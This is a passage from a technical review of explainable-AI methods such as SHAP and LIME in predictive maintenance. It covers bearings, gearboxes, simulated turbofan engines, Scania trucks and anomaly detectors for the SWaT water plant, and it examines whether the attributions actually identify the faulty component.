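The isolation forest detected about 428 of the 453 faulty records, with no false alarms. In about 94% of all 453, it both detected the fault and named the outer race. MCD had the highest F1 score for detection on both datasets, but its diagnoses were less reliable: it named the wrong part of the bearing in nearly one alarm in five and the wrong gearbox stage in two out of five. Nearest neighbours and CBLOF did badly on the bearing and very well on the gearbox, so an engineer could not have chosen a detector for one machine from results on the other.

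Brito and colleagues checked these diagnoses against known faults, which few studies of rotating machinery do. But the bearing result comes from a single failure. All 453 records show the same crack getting worse, so the method would not necessarily be right for 99.6% of bearings. They also dated the start of the fault to when the outer-race frequency became visible in the envelope spectrum, so earlier records, which would have been the hardest to diagnose, count as normal.

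All the gearbox damage was in the first stage, and four of the six features that could decide the diagnosis belong to that stage. A random choice among the six would therefore be right 67% of the time, more often than MCD was. Neither test compared SHAP with a simpler rule, such as choosing the fault frequency that has risen furthest above its normal level, so the results can't show how much SHAP adds.

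SHAP took about 0.3 seconds per alarm. Local-DIFFI, a method made for isolation forests, took less than 0.05 seconds. It scores a feature by how quickly the trees isolate the alarm when they split on that feature. Its rankings were broadly similar to SHAP's, but it named the wrong part more often. Most maintainers would prefer SHAP, because Local-DIFFI saves only about a quarter of a second per alarm.

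### Imbalance, misalignment and looseness

The third dataset covers the other faults in the opening table, except gear damage. The researchers unbalanced, misaligned or loosened parts of a test rig, or combined these faults, and measured the energy at 1×, 2×, 3× and 4×. Several faults raise the same bands, so Brito and colleagues did not let SHAP choose a diagnosis. They gave the ranking to a specialist as a guide. These are the features that ranked first most often, with the share of records in which they did so:

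| Fault | Isolation forest | HBOS |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | 1× (56%) | 3× (51%) |
| Misalignment | 2× (45%) | 3× (61%) |
| Looseness | 2× (46%) | 2× (48%) |
| Combined | 2× (43%) | 4× (87%) |

HBOS was the best detector on this dataset, with an F1 score of 99.2, but it usually ranked the same feature first for imbalance and misalignment. With the isolation forest, 2× was the most common top feature for three conditions and also ranked first in 16% of the imbalance records. Given the dataset's mix of faults, and assuming the detector catches all faults equally well, a ranking led by 2× would indicate misalignment only about 54% of the time. A crew that always responded by realigning the shafts would make the wrong repair, or an incomplete one, nearly half the time.

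Brito and colleagues suggest that a detector may use 2× for comparison, for example by checking that 1× is large relative to 2× to recognise imbalance. SHAP would then attribute part of the detection to 2×. They also accept that the rankings vary for looseness and combined faults, because every feature is relevant to those faults. No ranking could be wrong by that standard, so the explanations for these two conditions are only plausible.

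### Moving the explanation into the spectrum

Many newer systems skip the features and feed the raw vibration into a neural network. SHAP then gives a score to each of thousands of instants, and Decker and colleagues call the result incomprehensible. They solve this without retraining the network. Any vibration can be written as an envelope $A(t)$ multiplied by a fast oscillation:

$$x(t) = A(t)\cos\theta(t)$$

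The attribution method changes one frequency in the spectrum of $A$, keeps $\theta$ fixed, rebuilds the vibration signal and runs it through the network. It therefore assigns scores to frequencies, such as 108 Hz. Decker and colleagues add up the share of the attribution at the outer-race frequency and ten of its multiples, allowing for the 2% deviation. A high share means that the network relies on the same evidence an engineer would use.

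They trained three networks on bearings with artificial outer-ring damage at 1,500 turns a minute, then tested them on real damage at the same speed and at 900 turns a minute. For comparison, they used a simple rule that reports a fault when enough of the envelope's energy is at the outer-race frequency and its multiples:

| Model | Faults found, 1,500 rpm | Correct alarms, 1,500 rpm | Faults found, 900 rpm | Correct alarms, 900 rpm |
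|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 95.6% | 98.8% | 58.1% | 99.4% |
| LSTM | 81.4% | 99.1% | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Fully connected network | 63.9% | 95.8% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Envelope rule | 75.1% | 70.1% | 84.4% | 65.7% |

On faults that the envelope rule could detect, the convolutional network had the largest share of its attribution on the expected frequencies, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The three networks ranked in the same order at detecting real faults. This suggests that engineers could use attributions to choose a network before installing it, although two rankings of three networks would match by chance one time in six.

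All the networks missed many faults at the lower speed, possibly because fault frequencies change with speed. For the bearing in the earlier example, the outer-race frequency would drop from 90 to 54 Hz, so a network that had learned to detect the fault at 90 Hz would miss it. The envelope rule, which recalculates the frequency, detected far more faults than the networks, though a larger share of its alarms were false than with the convolutional network or the LSTM. The rule also had an advantage because Decker and colleagues tuned its threshold separately on each dataset.

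For faults that the envelope rule could not detect, much less of the attribution fell on the expected frequencies. The networks were using some other sign of damage, so the explanation no longer identified the outer ring. An engineer who can't see the fault in the spectrum gets little help from the explanation. Every fault in this experiment was on an outer ring, so Decker and colleagues did not test whether the attributions can distinguish one damaged part from another.

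Chen and colleagues address the related problem of faults that share a frequency. In the CWRU data, damage to the inner race and damage to a ball both make the machine ring at around 3,300 Hz. When SHAP scored only the ringing frequency, it gave that band both positive and negative contributions to the same diagnosis. CS-SHAP scores each pair of frequencies, one for the ringing and one for the rate of the impacts, and this separated the two faults.

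Chen and colleagues first tested CS-SHAP on simulated signals in which they had decided what distinguished each fault, so they could check its explanations against a known answer. One component was present in every class and could not help with the diagnosis, and CS-SHAP correctly gave it no contribution. For the CWRU bearings, they knew which part was damaged but had to work out the typical frequencies of each fault from the recordings. The network identified the four conditions with 100% accuracy, but each condition had only 119 segments of a sixth of a second, or at most 20 seconds of vibration. This is weak evidence of how well the network would work on a different bearing of the same type.

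Ball damage remained difficult. Its impacts were spread from 0 to 200 Hz instead of forming a clear peak. *SHapley Estimated Explanation (SHEP)* (2025), which introduces a faster approximation of SHAP, reports the same difficulty. Two simpler attribution methods performed poorly in the envelope spectrum for healthy bearings and ball faults, while SHAP remained reliable.

Another option is to compare the network's behaviour with examples that engineers already understand. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts* (2023) uses simulated high-frequency resonances as examples and measures how they relate to the network's decisions.

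### Explanations that nobody checked

Some studies judge an explanation by whether it makes physical sense. *CARLE* (Razzaq and Zhao, 2025) predicts the remaining useful life of bearings. It uses two datasets of bearings that ran to failure, XJTU-SY (15 bearings) and PRONOSTIA (16 bearings). For each of two accelerometers, it calculates seven features, including energy, kurtosis, standard deviation and dominant frequency (the frequency with the most energy). It then predicts remaining life from these features with a combination of neural networks and a random forest.

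Razzaq and Zhao applied LIME to one record from early in the wear and one from late, then averaged the results over many records, and also ran SHAP. With both methods, the standard deviation had the most influence overall, followed by the dominant frequency. They conclude that the model reflects the physical process of wear, because damage makes vibration more variable and a shift in the dominant frequency can indicate a cracked race.

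The first half of this argument applies to almost any fault. The square of the RMS is $\mu^2 + \sigma^2$, so for a vibration centred on zero, the standard deviation equals the RMS. CARLE's most important feature is therefore one that Brito and colleagues removed because it doesn't identify a fault.

The second half depends on which frequencies the software can detect. Razzaq and Zhao search from a third of the operating frequency to three times that frequency. For the XJTU-SY bearings used in training, which ran at 35 Hz, the range is 12 to 105 Hz. At that speed, a bearing with the proportions in the earlier example would have fault frequencies of 126 and 189 Hz, both out of range. For PRONOSTIA, they give the operating frequency as 100 Hz, although the shafts turned only 25 to 30 times a second. The search would therefore reach 300 Hz and include both fault frequencies. Even then, a high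 SHAP score shows only that the dominant frequency influenced the prediction. A maintainer would have to compare that frequency with the bearing's fault frequencies to identify the damaged part.

Razzaq and Zhao could have tested their interpretation, because they label their PRONOSTIA results with fault types. If the explanations were specific to the fault, a bearing with a damaged inner race should produce a different ranking from one with a damaged outer race.

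*Explainable Predictive Maintenance of Rotating Machines Using LIME, SHAP, PDP, ICE* (Gawde, Patil and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways to interpret models' results on a machine with several sensors and five classes of fault: LIME, SHAP, partial dependence plots (PDP) and individual conditional expectation (ICE). PDP shows how the model's average output changes with one feature, while ICE draws a separate curve for each record. ICE can therefore reveal effects that cancel out in the average, such as a feature that makes a diagnosis more likely in some records and less likely in others. Gawde and colleagues' summary of the study does not report how often each method's top feature matches the fault, which would be the natural test with five known fault classes.

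### The sensor, the part or both

Franco de la Peña and colleagues class one rotating-machinery system as not actionable because it applies SHAP to separate features without adding up the SHAP values for each sensor. Their description fits Brito and colleagues' system, although they give its window as 100 seconds and the bearing records last only one second. They mention kurtosis and RMS as its features but not the fault frequencies, the features Brito and colleagues use for diagnosis.

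Summing SHAP values by sensor would not have helped in Brito and colleagues' bearing and gearbox tests. The features for each test appear to come from a single accelerometer, so the sum would assign that sensor 100% of the attribution at every alarm. The separate features were more informative because they distinguished one bearing race from the other and one gearbox stage from the other.

It is a better argument for machines with several sensors. Brito and colleagues' bearing came from a rig with four bearings of the same model on one shaft. Identical bearings at the same speed have identical fault frequencies, so a peak at the outer-race frequency doesn't show which of the four is damaged. Suppose that a shaft has two such bearings, A and B, with an accelerometer on each, and that SHAP divides an alarm as follows (the numbers are invented):

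| Feature | Sensor at bearing A | Sensor at bearing B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer-race frequency | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1× | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Kurtosis | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Only the full table points to outer-race damage at bearing A, which is enough for the maintainer to order a replacement. From the totals by sensor, the maintainer can tell only that the problem is at bearing A's end of the shaft, and the totals by feature indicate outer-race damage but not which bearing has it. The sensor at B also reacts because vibration travels along the shaft and through the casing.

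The explanation should be as detailed as the repair requires. A crew normally replaces the whole bearing, whichever race has cracked, so the software could group the outer-race, inner-race and ball frequencies and their multiples as "bearing A". Grouping them before calculating the Shapley values would keep the result from depending on how many multiples the engineer included, just as it does for the codes of a valve.

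For Brito and colleagues' bearing, CBLOF named the outer race in only 5% of alarms, but the other possible answers, the inner race and the balls, would have led to the same repair. A more useful test would include bearing damage, imbalance, misalignment and looseness on the same machine, and count how often the explanation leads to the right maintenance job.

Maintenance also has to be done at the right time. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* that a machinist may not be able to tell from a SHAP plot whether to replace a worn tool.

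When damage produces no clear fault frequency, as with some ball faults, the software cannot reliably name the damaged part. It can still report that RMS or kurtosis has risen at a particular sensor. The maintainer then knows which end of the machine to examine, and can take a longer recording there or inspect the bearing at the next planned stop.

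## Turbofan engines

An airline needs to know how much longer an engine can fly. Researchers call this the engine's remaining useful life (RUL) and count it in cycles (usually flights). Most research has concentrated on RUL, according to *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026), but an airline also needs to know which part is wearing out so that it can plan a repair.

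In a turbofan, some of the air from the fan flows around the engine's core. The rest passes through a low-pressure compressor (LPC), a high-pressure compressor (HPC), a burner, a high-pressure turbine (HPT) and a low-pressure turbine (LPT). One shaft connects the HPC to the HPT, and another connects the fan and the LPC to the LPT. Sensors along the engine measure temperatures, pressures and shaft speeds.

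### Two simulated fleets

Failure data are scarce for engines too, and manufacturers rarely share what they have. Researchers therefore rely on NASA's engine simulator, C-MAPSS (Commercial Modular Aero-Propulsion System Simulation), and two datasets it produced. The older, from 2008, is also called C-MAPSS. NASA's catalogue page, *CMAPSS Jet Engine Simulated Data*, describes four subsets, FD001 to FD004. Each engine starts out working normally and later develops a fault. The training records continue until the engine fails, while the test records stop before failure, and the model has to predict how many cycles are left.

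Arias Chao, Kulkarni and colleagues introduced the newer dataset, N-CMAPSS, in *Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Dataset under Real Flight Conditions for Prognostics and Diagnostics* (2021). They fed the simulator flight conditions recorded on a commercial jet and simulated wear in all five rotating components. Each component has two health parameters, efficiency and flow capacity, which decline slowly at first and then faster once a fault sets in. The fault begins after fewer flights when the flights are longer. In three example engines, it began after 19 long flights, 24 medium flights and 36 short flights, respectively.

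| Dataset | Flight conditions | Parts that develop faults | What the files contain about the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD001 | One | HPC | The same fault in every engine |
| FD002 | Six | HPC | The same fault in every engine |
| FD003 | One | HPC, fan | No label for each engine |
| FD004 | Six | HPC, fan | No label for each engine |
| N-CMAPSS | Recorded flights | Fan, LPC, HPC, HPT, LPT | Ten health parameters for each engine over its whole life |

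The HPC is the worn part in every FD001 engine, so software that always answered "HPC" would be right every time. This subset therefore can't be used to test whether an explanation distinguishes one worn part from another. FD003 and FD004 don't record which part is worn in each engine. Of these datasets, only N-CMAPSS allows a proper test.

### Predicting the remaining life

A healthy engine's readings contain little information about when it will fail, so most researchers cap the target. If an engine fails at cycle $T$, the value the model should predict at cycle $t$ is

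$$y_t = \min(125,\; T - t)$$

Researchers usually report the root mean square error (RMSE), in cycles. They often add NASA's score, which penalises late predictions more heavily because an engine might fail before its overhaul. Predicting 20 cycles too many adds 6.4 points to the score, and predicting 20 too few adds 3.7.

*A Deep Learning-Based Stacking Ensemble Framework for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life* (Hossain, Seyam and colleagues, 2026) combines four neural networks and reaches an RMSE of 9.99 cycles on FD001 and 8.61 on FD003. The framework outputs a single number for remaining useful life and doesn't identify a component.

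### From a window of readings to one score per sensor

The usual way to explain such a prediction takes four steps:

1. The network reads a window of recent cycles. With 14 sensors and 30 cycles, this is 420 readings.
2. Convolutional layers detect short patterns, LSTM layers combine them over time, and the network outputs the remaining life.
3. SHAP compares this prediction with the average prediction for the background data, and divides the difference among the 420 readings.
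4. The software adds up the shares of each sensor's readings: $\phi_j = \sum_t \phi_{j,t}$.

Suppose that the average prediction is 85 cycles and that the network gives one engine 35. SHAP then has to account for −50 cycles (the numbers are invented):

| Sensor | What it measures | Summed SHAP value |
|---|---|---|
| Ps30 | Static pressure at the HPC outlet | −18 |
| T50 | Temperature at the LPT outlet | −14 |
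| Phi | Fuel flow divided by Ps30 | −9 |
| Nc | Speed of the core shaft | +3 |
| Ten others | | −12 |

The sum can hide a sensor that matters. If T50's earlier readings added 6 cycles and its later ones subtracted 6, its total would be zero. Treating each sensor as one player from the start can also give scores that differ from the sums, as it did for the water plant's devices.

The turbofan system that Franco de la Peña and colleagues class as actionable comes from a 2020 conference paper by Chang Woo Hong and four co-authors, who used SHAP with a CNN-LSTM, a network that combines convolutional and LSTM layers. The same group describes a similar model in a longer journal article, *Remaining Useful Life Prognosis for Turbofan Engine Using Explainable Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2020). That model has three convolutional layers, three LSTM layers and two more LSTM layers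 that read the data both forwards and backwards. Hong and colleagues trained it on 100 engines from FD001 and tested it on another 100. It did best with 14 of the 21 sensors, with an RMSE of 10.41 cycles.

Across the test engines, Phi and Ps30 had the most influence on the predictions. Hong and colleagues suggest that maintaining the HPC may therefore affect an engine's life. This fits the data, since the HPC is the only part that develops a fault in FD001.

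Their explanation of a single engine is less convincing. They read a negative SHAP value as a sign that the "corresponding component" is deteriorating. For engine 41, the sensors with negative values were Phi, the engine pressure ratio and W32, which measures cooling air for the LPT. By this rule, a mechanic would inspect the LPT, although the fault is in the HPC. The negative value for the engine pressure ratio is also odd, because Hossain and colleagues discard that channel as one of seven that are flat in FD001. A reading that is the same in every engine should have a Shapley value of zero.

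Hong and colleagues caution that SHAP explains a prediction and is not an absolute guide to managing a real engine. But in their conclusions they write "sensors (i.e., components)", as if the two were interchangeable.

The LIME explanations in *An Explainable Regression Framework for Predicting Remaining Useful Life of Machines* (2022) have the same problem. One of them lists a sensor 1 reading of 518.67 or less, which the paper interprets as a sign that a component is in poor condition. But sensor 1 measures the temperature of the air entering the fan, which no engine repair would change. The value 518.67 is in degrees Rankine and equals 15 °C, the standard air temperature at sea level.

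### Why a high-scoring temperature sensor is rarely the thing to repair

A worn compressor needs more power to compress the same amount of air, so the engine burns more fuel and the exhaust gets hotter. A fault in the HPC therefore raises T50, even though the T50 sensor is at the other end of the engine, behind the LPT. The sensor is working correctly, and replacing it would not extend the engine's life.

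Wear in one part affects readings throughout the engine. Hong and colleagues report that 14 of the 21 sensors drift as the engine deteriorates. These include LPC outlet temperature and fan speed, though neither the LPC nor the fan develops a fault in FD001.

Naming the sensor was enough to locate the problem in the water plant when someone had falsified that sensor's reading. In these simulated engines, the sensors never cause the fault, so a method that names a sensor always names a healthy part.

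### Different methods, different sensors

Ndao, Youness and colleagues, in *Enhancing Explainability in Predictive Maintenance*, used three methods to explain an LSTM's prediction for the same engine in FD004. Besides LIME and Kernel SHAP, they tried L2X, which looks for the small set of inputs that carries the most information about the prediction. The most important sensors were:

| Method | Sensors |
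|---|---|
| LIME | T50, Ps30, W31 (HPT cooling air), T24 (temperature at the LPC outlet) |
| Kernel SHAP | Bypass ratio, bleed enthalpy, W31, W32 |
| L2X | T30 (temperature at the HPC outlet), T50, corrected core speed |

The LIME and SHAP lists share only W31, and no sensor is on all three lists. The fault must be in the HPC, the fan or both, but a mechanic couldn't tell which from any of these lists.

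Ndao and colleagues then compared the methods on six measures of quality. Kernel SHAP scored best overall, with LIME close behind on most measures. The measures test properties such as whether similar engines get similar explanations and whether disturbing the unimportant inputs leaves the prediction unchanged. None of them tests whether the explanation points to the worn part, and FD004 has no labels to check this against.

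No published study appears to have used ALE to explain remaining-life predictions on either NASA dataset. An ALE curve for a variable such as T50 could help engineers check a model for a whole fleet but would be less useful for deciding what to do with one engine.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, tested whether explanations are faithful to the network. They replaced the 20% of readings with the highest scores by the sensors' average values and measured how far the prediction moved. They did not run Kernel SHAP, because scoring every reading would have taken too much computing. For 40 engines in FD001, the results were:

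| Method | Change in predicted life | Agreement after adding noise | Agreement after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 35.8 cycles | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Occlusion (blanking out a few readings at a time) | 35.3 cycles | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Attention weights | 12.6 cycles | 0.98 | Not tested |

The last two columns are rank correlations, where 1 means an identical ranking. Small amounts of sensor noise hardly changed the explanations, but retraining the same LSTM from a different random start changed them considerably. An airline that retrained its model could therefore get a different list of sensors for an engine whose condition had not changed.

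The attention weights come from a different type of network and score only moments in time, so they can't single out a sensor. Nguyen and colleagues also don't report the effect of blanking out a random 20% of the readings, which would show how much of the 35 cycles is due to choosing the right ones. They recommend that engineers file each explanation with the model's accuracy, the results of the deletion test and the agreement after retraining. These are sensible checks on the model, but an explanation could pass them all and still lead a mechanic to the wrong part of the engine.

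### From a pattern of sensors to a component

To identify the worn part, engineers have to look at how several readings change together. Suppose that three kinds of wear have these effects on two temperatures (the numbers are invented):

| Worn part | Rise in T30 | Rise in T50 |
|---|---|---|
| HPC | 4° | 6° |
| HPT | 0° | 6° |
| Fan | 2° | 6° |

An engineer can't tell a worn fan, HPC and HPT apart from T50 alone. With T30 as well, the engineer can tell a worn HPC from a worn HPT. But a rise of 2° in T30 and 6° in T50 could come from a worn fan, or from an HPC and an HPT that are each half as worn. The engineer would need a third sensor with a different pattern to decide.

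Engineers have long worked backwards from readings to components in this way, a method called gas path analysis. Henry and colleagues explain that this is difficult because an engine has fewer independent measurements than its ten health parameters, so several combinations of wear can fit the same readings.

*Interpretable Prognostics with Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes building the mapping into the model, using a network that first estimates whether each component is faulty and then predicts the engine's remaining life from those estimates. *Shapley-based Explainable AI for Clustering Applications in Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis* (2023) instead looks for groups of engines with similar explanations, using 129 features per flight from a version of the newer NASA data with labelled failure modes. Both approaches depend on knowing which component was at fault in past engines, either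 to train the network or to check what each group means.

### A tree of rules

Henry and colleagues published the most detailed test of such a mapping in November 2026. Their model is a fuzzy tree, a hierarchy of if-then rules in which a reading can be partly "high" and partly "medium". It takes 13 numbers per flight, the average of each sensor while cruising, and processes them in four stages:

1. **Health:** for each of the ten health parameters, 27 rules estimate its value from three sensors. One rule gives a value for HPC efficiency when T30 is high, P15 (the pressure in the bypass duct) is low and P40 (the pressure at the burner outlet) is medium.
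2. **Component damage:** a fixed formula converts each estimate to a number from 0 (healthy) to 1 (failed), and each component takes the worse of its two numbers.
3. **Shaft damage:** further rules combine the components on each shaft.
4. **Remaining life:** the last set of rules converts the damage on the two shafts into cycles. If either shaft reaches 1, the remaining life is 0.

Henry and colleagues fitted the health rules to the simulator's true values and then froze the rules. They adjusted only 63 of the 333 parameters to predict remaining life, so this training couldn't turn "HPC efficiency" into a general measure of the engine's age.

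The tree's RMSE was 8.44 cycles on ten test engines in which all five components wear, and 11.51 on all 39 test engines. The most comparable model, a network with 10,631 parameters, reached 8.20 on a similar test across all faults. Henry and colleagues also capped the remaining life, which lowers the error. The tree is therefore much smaller than competing models but not more accurate.

Its advantage is that engineers can compare the component stage with the truth. Henry and colleagues tried all 286 combinations of three sensors for each health parameter and checked two things on engines left out of training. The estimate had to rise and fall with the true value, and it had to stay low when the fault was on the other shaft. In the table, the last column gives the average response to a fault on the other shaft as a share of the response to the component's own wear, so lower is better:

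| Health parameter | Rank correlation with the truth | Response to the wrong shaft |
|---|---|---|
| HPC efficiency | 0.77 | 26% |
| HPC flow | 0.71 | 34% |
| HPT flow | 0.72 | 40% |
| LPT efficiency | 0.77 | 46% |
| HPT efficiency | 0.74 | 50% |
| LPT flow | 0.90 | 58% |
| Fan, both parameters | 0.44–0.72 | 60–85% |
| LPC, both parameters | 0.48–0.70 | 68–89% |

Henry and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.50 and a response to the wrong shaft of at most 60%. Six parameters passed, but only the two for the HPC and the one for LPT efficiency passed comfortably. No combination of sensors passed for the fan or the LPC. The six passing results may look better than they are, because each is the best of 286 attempts.

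LPT flow shows why correlation isn't enough. Its estimate has the highest correlation in the table but responds more than half as strongly to faults on the other shaft, so a mechanic who trusted it could easily overhaul the wrong turbine.

Henry and colleagues also never checked whether the tree can distinguish between the HPC and the HPT, which are on the same shaft. This distinction matters for repairs. At best, their results support narrowing the search to one shaft.

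The choice of sensors is further evidence against inferring the faulty component from a single sensor. T30, the temperature at the HPC outlet, is among the three inputs for five of the six successful parameters, including both for the LPT. A high SHAP value for T30 could therefore point to the HPC, the HPT or the LPT.

Fan faults are the most worrying gap. When Henry and colleagues trained the tree without the engines that had only a fan fault and then tested it on them, the error rose to 19.59 cycles. The estimated damage rose too little, so the tree predicted too much remaining life. They suggest that the engine's controller may hide the fault by keeping the fan speed constant at cruise, so that the wear shows up in fuel flow and temperatures, which other faults also change. Readings from take-off might reveal more, but their model doesn't use them.

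Letting the component stage adapt to predict remaining life reduced the average error on the multi-fault engines from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles, but the stage's values no longer represented the health of any component. An airline deciding what to overhaul would probably accept an extra cycle or two of error to keep that information.

### Choosing sensors for a fleet

SHAP can also help an airline decide which sensors are worth maintaining on ageing engines. In *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework*, Dogga, Sathyan and Cohen (2025) trained a small network on FD001 with 18 inputs and kept the five with the most influence across all the test data. Their claim to use 70% less data refers to this reduction.

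They then sorted the data into clusters and checked how well these matched four maintenance categories, from "great" to "schedule", for engines with 50 cycles or fewer left. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.36 with all 18 inputs and 0.30 with five. The score was already low with all 18 inputs and fell by about a sixth with five, though Dogga and colleagues call the quality similar. They don't report how accurately a network could predict remaining life from the five inputs alone.

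Choosing sensors for a fleet is a different task from explaining an alarm on one engine. The five inputs are the most useful on average in FD001, where every engine has the same fault. If another engine's fan were wearing out, the best evidence might come from a sensor that the airline had stopped maintaining. A mechanic also couldn't use the fleet's SHAP ranking to find out what is wrong with that engine.

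### What simulated engines leave out

The simulated engines in N-CMAPSS last about 100 flights at most, while real engines last for thousands. The simulated faults are limited to losses of efficiency and flow. The dataset also lacks readings from vibration sensors and from detectors for metal particles in the oil, which could provide more direct evidence of a damaged bearing.

In both datasets, the simulator adds random noise to the readings, but no sensor drifts or fails. Researchers therefore can't use these data to test whether an explanation distinguishes a hot engine from a faulty temperature sensor.

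The simulation includes almost no maintenance. Arias Chao and colleagues represent work between flights only as random variation in the health parameters, so no repair, such as replacing a compressor, changes the course of the wear. Every simulated engine runs until it fails, whereas airlines remove most real engines earlier and never find out how long they would have lasted. The data also include no workshop reports, so nobody can check whether an explanation would have led to the right overhaul.

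Henry and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly one in six reported aircraft faults ends with the crew finding nothing wrong. Every engine in the N-CMAPSS dataset has at least one component that wears out, so researchers can't use it to measure how often an explanation would lead a crew to take apart a healthy engine.

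## Fault diagnosis in process plants and on production lines

A chemical plant or steel mill contains many more kinds of equipment than an engine, so a repair crew needs a diagnosis that both locates the fault, by finding the device or stage responsible, and identifies it, by naming the type of fault.

In fault IDV12 of the Tennessee Eastman simulation, the temperature of the condenser's cooling water varies at random. A detector that raises an alarm has detected the fault, and software that points to the condenser has also located it. But a crew that took the condenser apart would find nothing wrong, and would look at the water supply only if the software also identified the fault as an unsteady cooling-water temperature.

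### Explaining the choice of a fault type

An anomaly detector outputs a single score, whereas a fault classifier outputs one for each fault type. SHAP therefore gives a separate set of attributions for each fault type when applied to a classifier.

Franco de la Peña and colleagues describe an industrial IoT system that diagnoses faults with a support vector machine, a classifier that separates the classes with the widest possible margin. SHAP scores each of the classifier's features, including the root mean square (RMS), the skewness and the shape factor. Skewness measures whether a signal's readings spread further on one side of their average than the other, and the shape factor is the RMS divided by the average size of the readings.

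In the simplest kind of support vector machine, the score for fault $k$ is a weighted sum of the features, and the fault with the highest score wins. If the features are independent, their Shapley values are

$$\phi_{k,i} = w_{k,i}\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_{k,i}$ is the weight of feature $i$ for fault $k$, and $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average in the background data. Suppose that the classifier has to choose between a damaged bearing and a loose mounting, and that both faults have the same average score (the numbers are invented):

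| Feature | Contribution to "damaged bearing" | Contribution to "loose mounting" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Skewness | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Shape factor | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 |

The classifier predicts a damaged bearing. RMS contributes most to that score, but it raises the other fault's score by the same amount, so it doesn't help distinguish the two faults, while the shape factor does. Because Shapley values are additive, an engineer can subtract one column from the other to see why the classifier scored one fault higher. A mechanic can use the last column to decide whether to tighten the bolts first.

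Engineers also need to choose the background data carefully, because a classifier's training data include faults. If they use those data as the background, SHAP compares the machine with a mixture of healthy and faulty ones, as in the test of ShaTS. A classifier can also assign only the labels it was trained on, so it will mislabel a new kind of fault, and SHAP will produce an explanation for the wrong label just as it would for a correct one.

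Franco de la Peña and colleagues class this system as not actionable, but a crew given a correct diagnosis of "loose mounting" already knows what to do. The attributions are then mainly useful for deciding whether to believe the diagnosis, and summing them by sensor could help show which mounting is loose.

### A truck component with no name

Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X in Heavy-Duty Scania Trucks*, applied SHAP to a classifier trained on data from real vehicles. The data cover 33,641 trucks and one engine component, whose identity Scania keeps secret. Because there is only one component, the fault's location is known in advance, and the fleet manager needs to know how urgent the repair is. The classifier uses each truck's latest readings to sort it into one of five classes, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (about to fail).

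The best model placed 3,052 of the 5,045 test trucks in class 4, the class for trucks about to fail. Only 51 of them belonged there, 73 belonged in classes 1 to 3, and 2,928 (96%) were healthy. The model missed nine of the 60 trucks that were about to fail.

The scoring rules encourage these false alarms. Sending a healthy truck to the workshop adds at most 10 penalty points, while treating a class 4 truck as healthy adds 500. A class 4 warning is therefore worthwhile even if the chance of imminent failure is only about 2%. Putting every truck in class 4 would add up to 49,671 penalty points, exactly the score of one earlier entry in the competition. The model of Dimidov and colleagues scored 37,733.

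According to SHAP, the most influential feature was the time step of the latest reading, which doesn't tell a mechanic what to repair. Late time steps pushed the prediction towards "healthy", and early to middle ones towards "about to fail". This seems backwards for a part that wears out. One possible reason is that the record of a truck whose component failed stops early, so a long record is a sign of survival.

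Most of the other influential features have names such as 397_31 and 459_19. Scania's engineers could presumably look up what these measure, but an outside mechanic couldn't. Dimidov and colleagues did not compare the explanations with known causes of failure. Most trucks in class 4 had no failure to explain, so for those SHAP could at best show why the model had mistaken a healthy truck for a failing one.

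### WaXAI

Most detectors for SWaT, the Singapore water plant, have no list of fault types, so the explanation has to locate the fault. *WaXAI* (Mathuros, Venugopalan and Adepu, 2024) applies SHAP, LIME and ALE to two of these detectors, ECOD and DeepSVDD. It applies integrated gradients only to DeepSVDD because ECOD doesn't provide the gradient that method needs.

*GiBy* (Venugopalan and Adepu, 2025), a later paper by two of the three WaXAI researchers, reports that the WaXAI team trained on about 24 minutes of normal data for each of the plant's six stages. If each stage has its own detector, an alarm shows the operator which stage to look at before any explanation method runs. ECOD took between 0.72 and 4.62 seconds to detect an anomaly, and DeepSVDD took about 16 seconds. Integrated gradients was the fastest explanation method, at 5.33 seconds. The operator receives a list of features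 with the most likely cause at the top.

*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that at least one of the two detectors flagged 40 of the 41 attacks. ECOD caught more attacks than the other detector but also raised more false alarms. A caption in the article reads "detected and identified all but one of 41 anomalies", but that count covers only detection.

Even the detection figure needs caution. The 41 attacks include five that had no physical effect and one on MV-504, the valve with no readings in the data. The detectors must have flagged at least five of these six. Some of those alarms may have been coincidences, and no explanation could have named MV-504.

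How well WaXAI locates the attacked device is unknown. Mathuros and colleagues' abstract mentions that they measured the effectiveness of the explanation methods but gives no figures. The public accounts don't report which devices each method identified or how often the top-ranked device was the attacked one. They also don't explain how the team adapted ALE, which describes a model's average behaviour over a whole dataset, to a single alarm.

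The University of Bristol, where the team worked, said that a score for the "perceived correctness and confidence" of the explanations was still in development. Such a score might measure how convincing an explanation is rather than whether it's right. Flaig writes in *'Explainable AI' could protect critical infrastructure from cyber-attacks* that operators would learn which sensor or actuator caused an anomaly and could go to one location instead of searching a whole system. This describes the goal well, but the article gives no success rate.

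Some newer work has the same gap. *ASTRO* (2026) presents a new detector for SWaT and concludes from a SHAP plot of a single attack window that the model located the attack correctly. It adds that the same logic applies to WADI, the sister plant.

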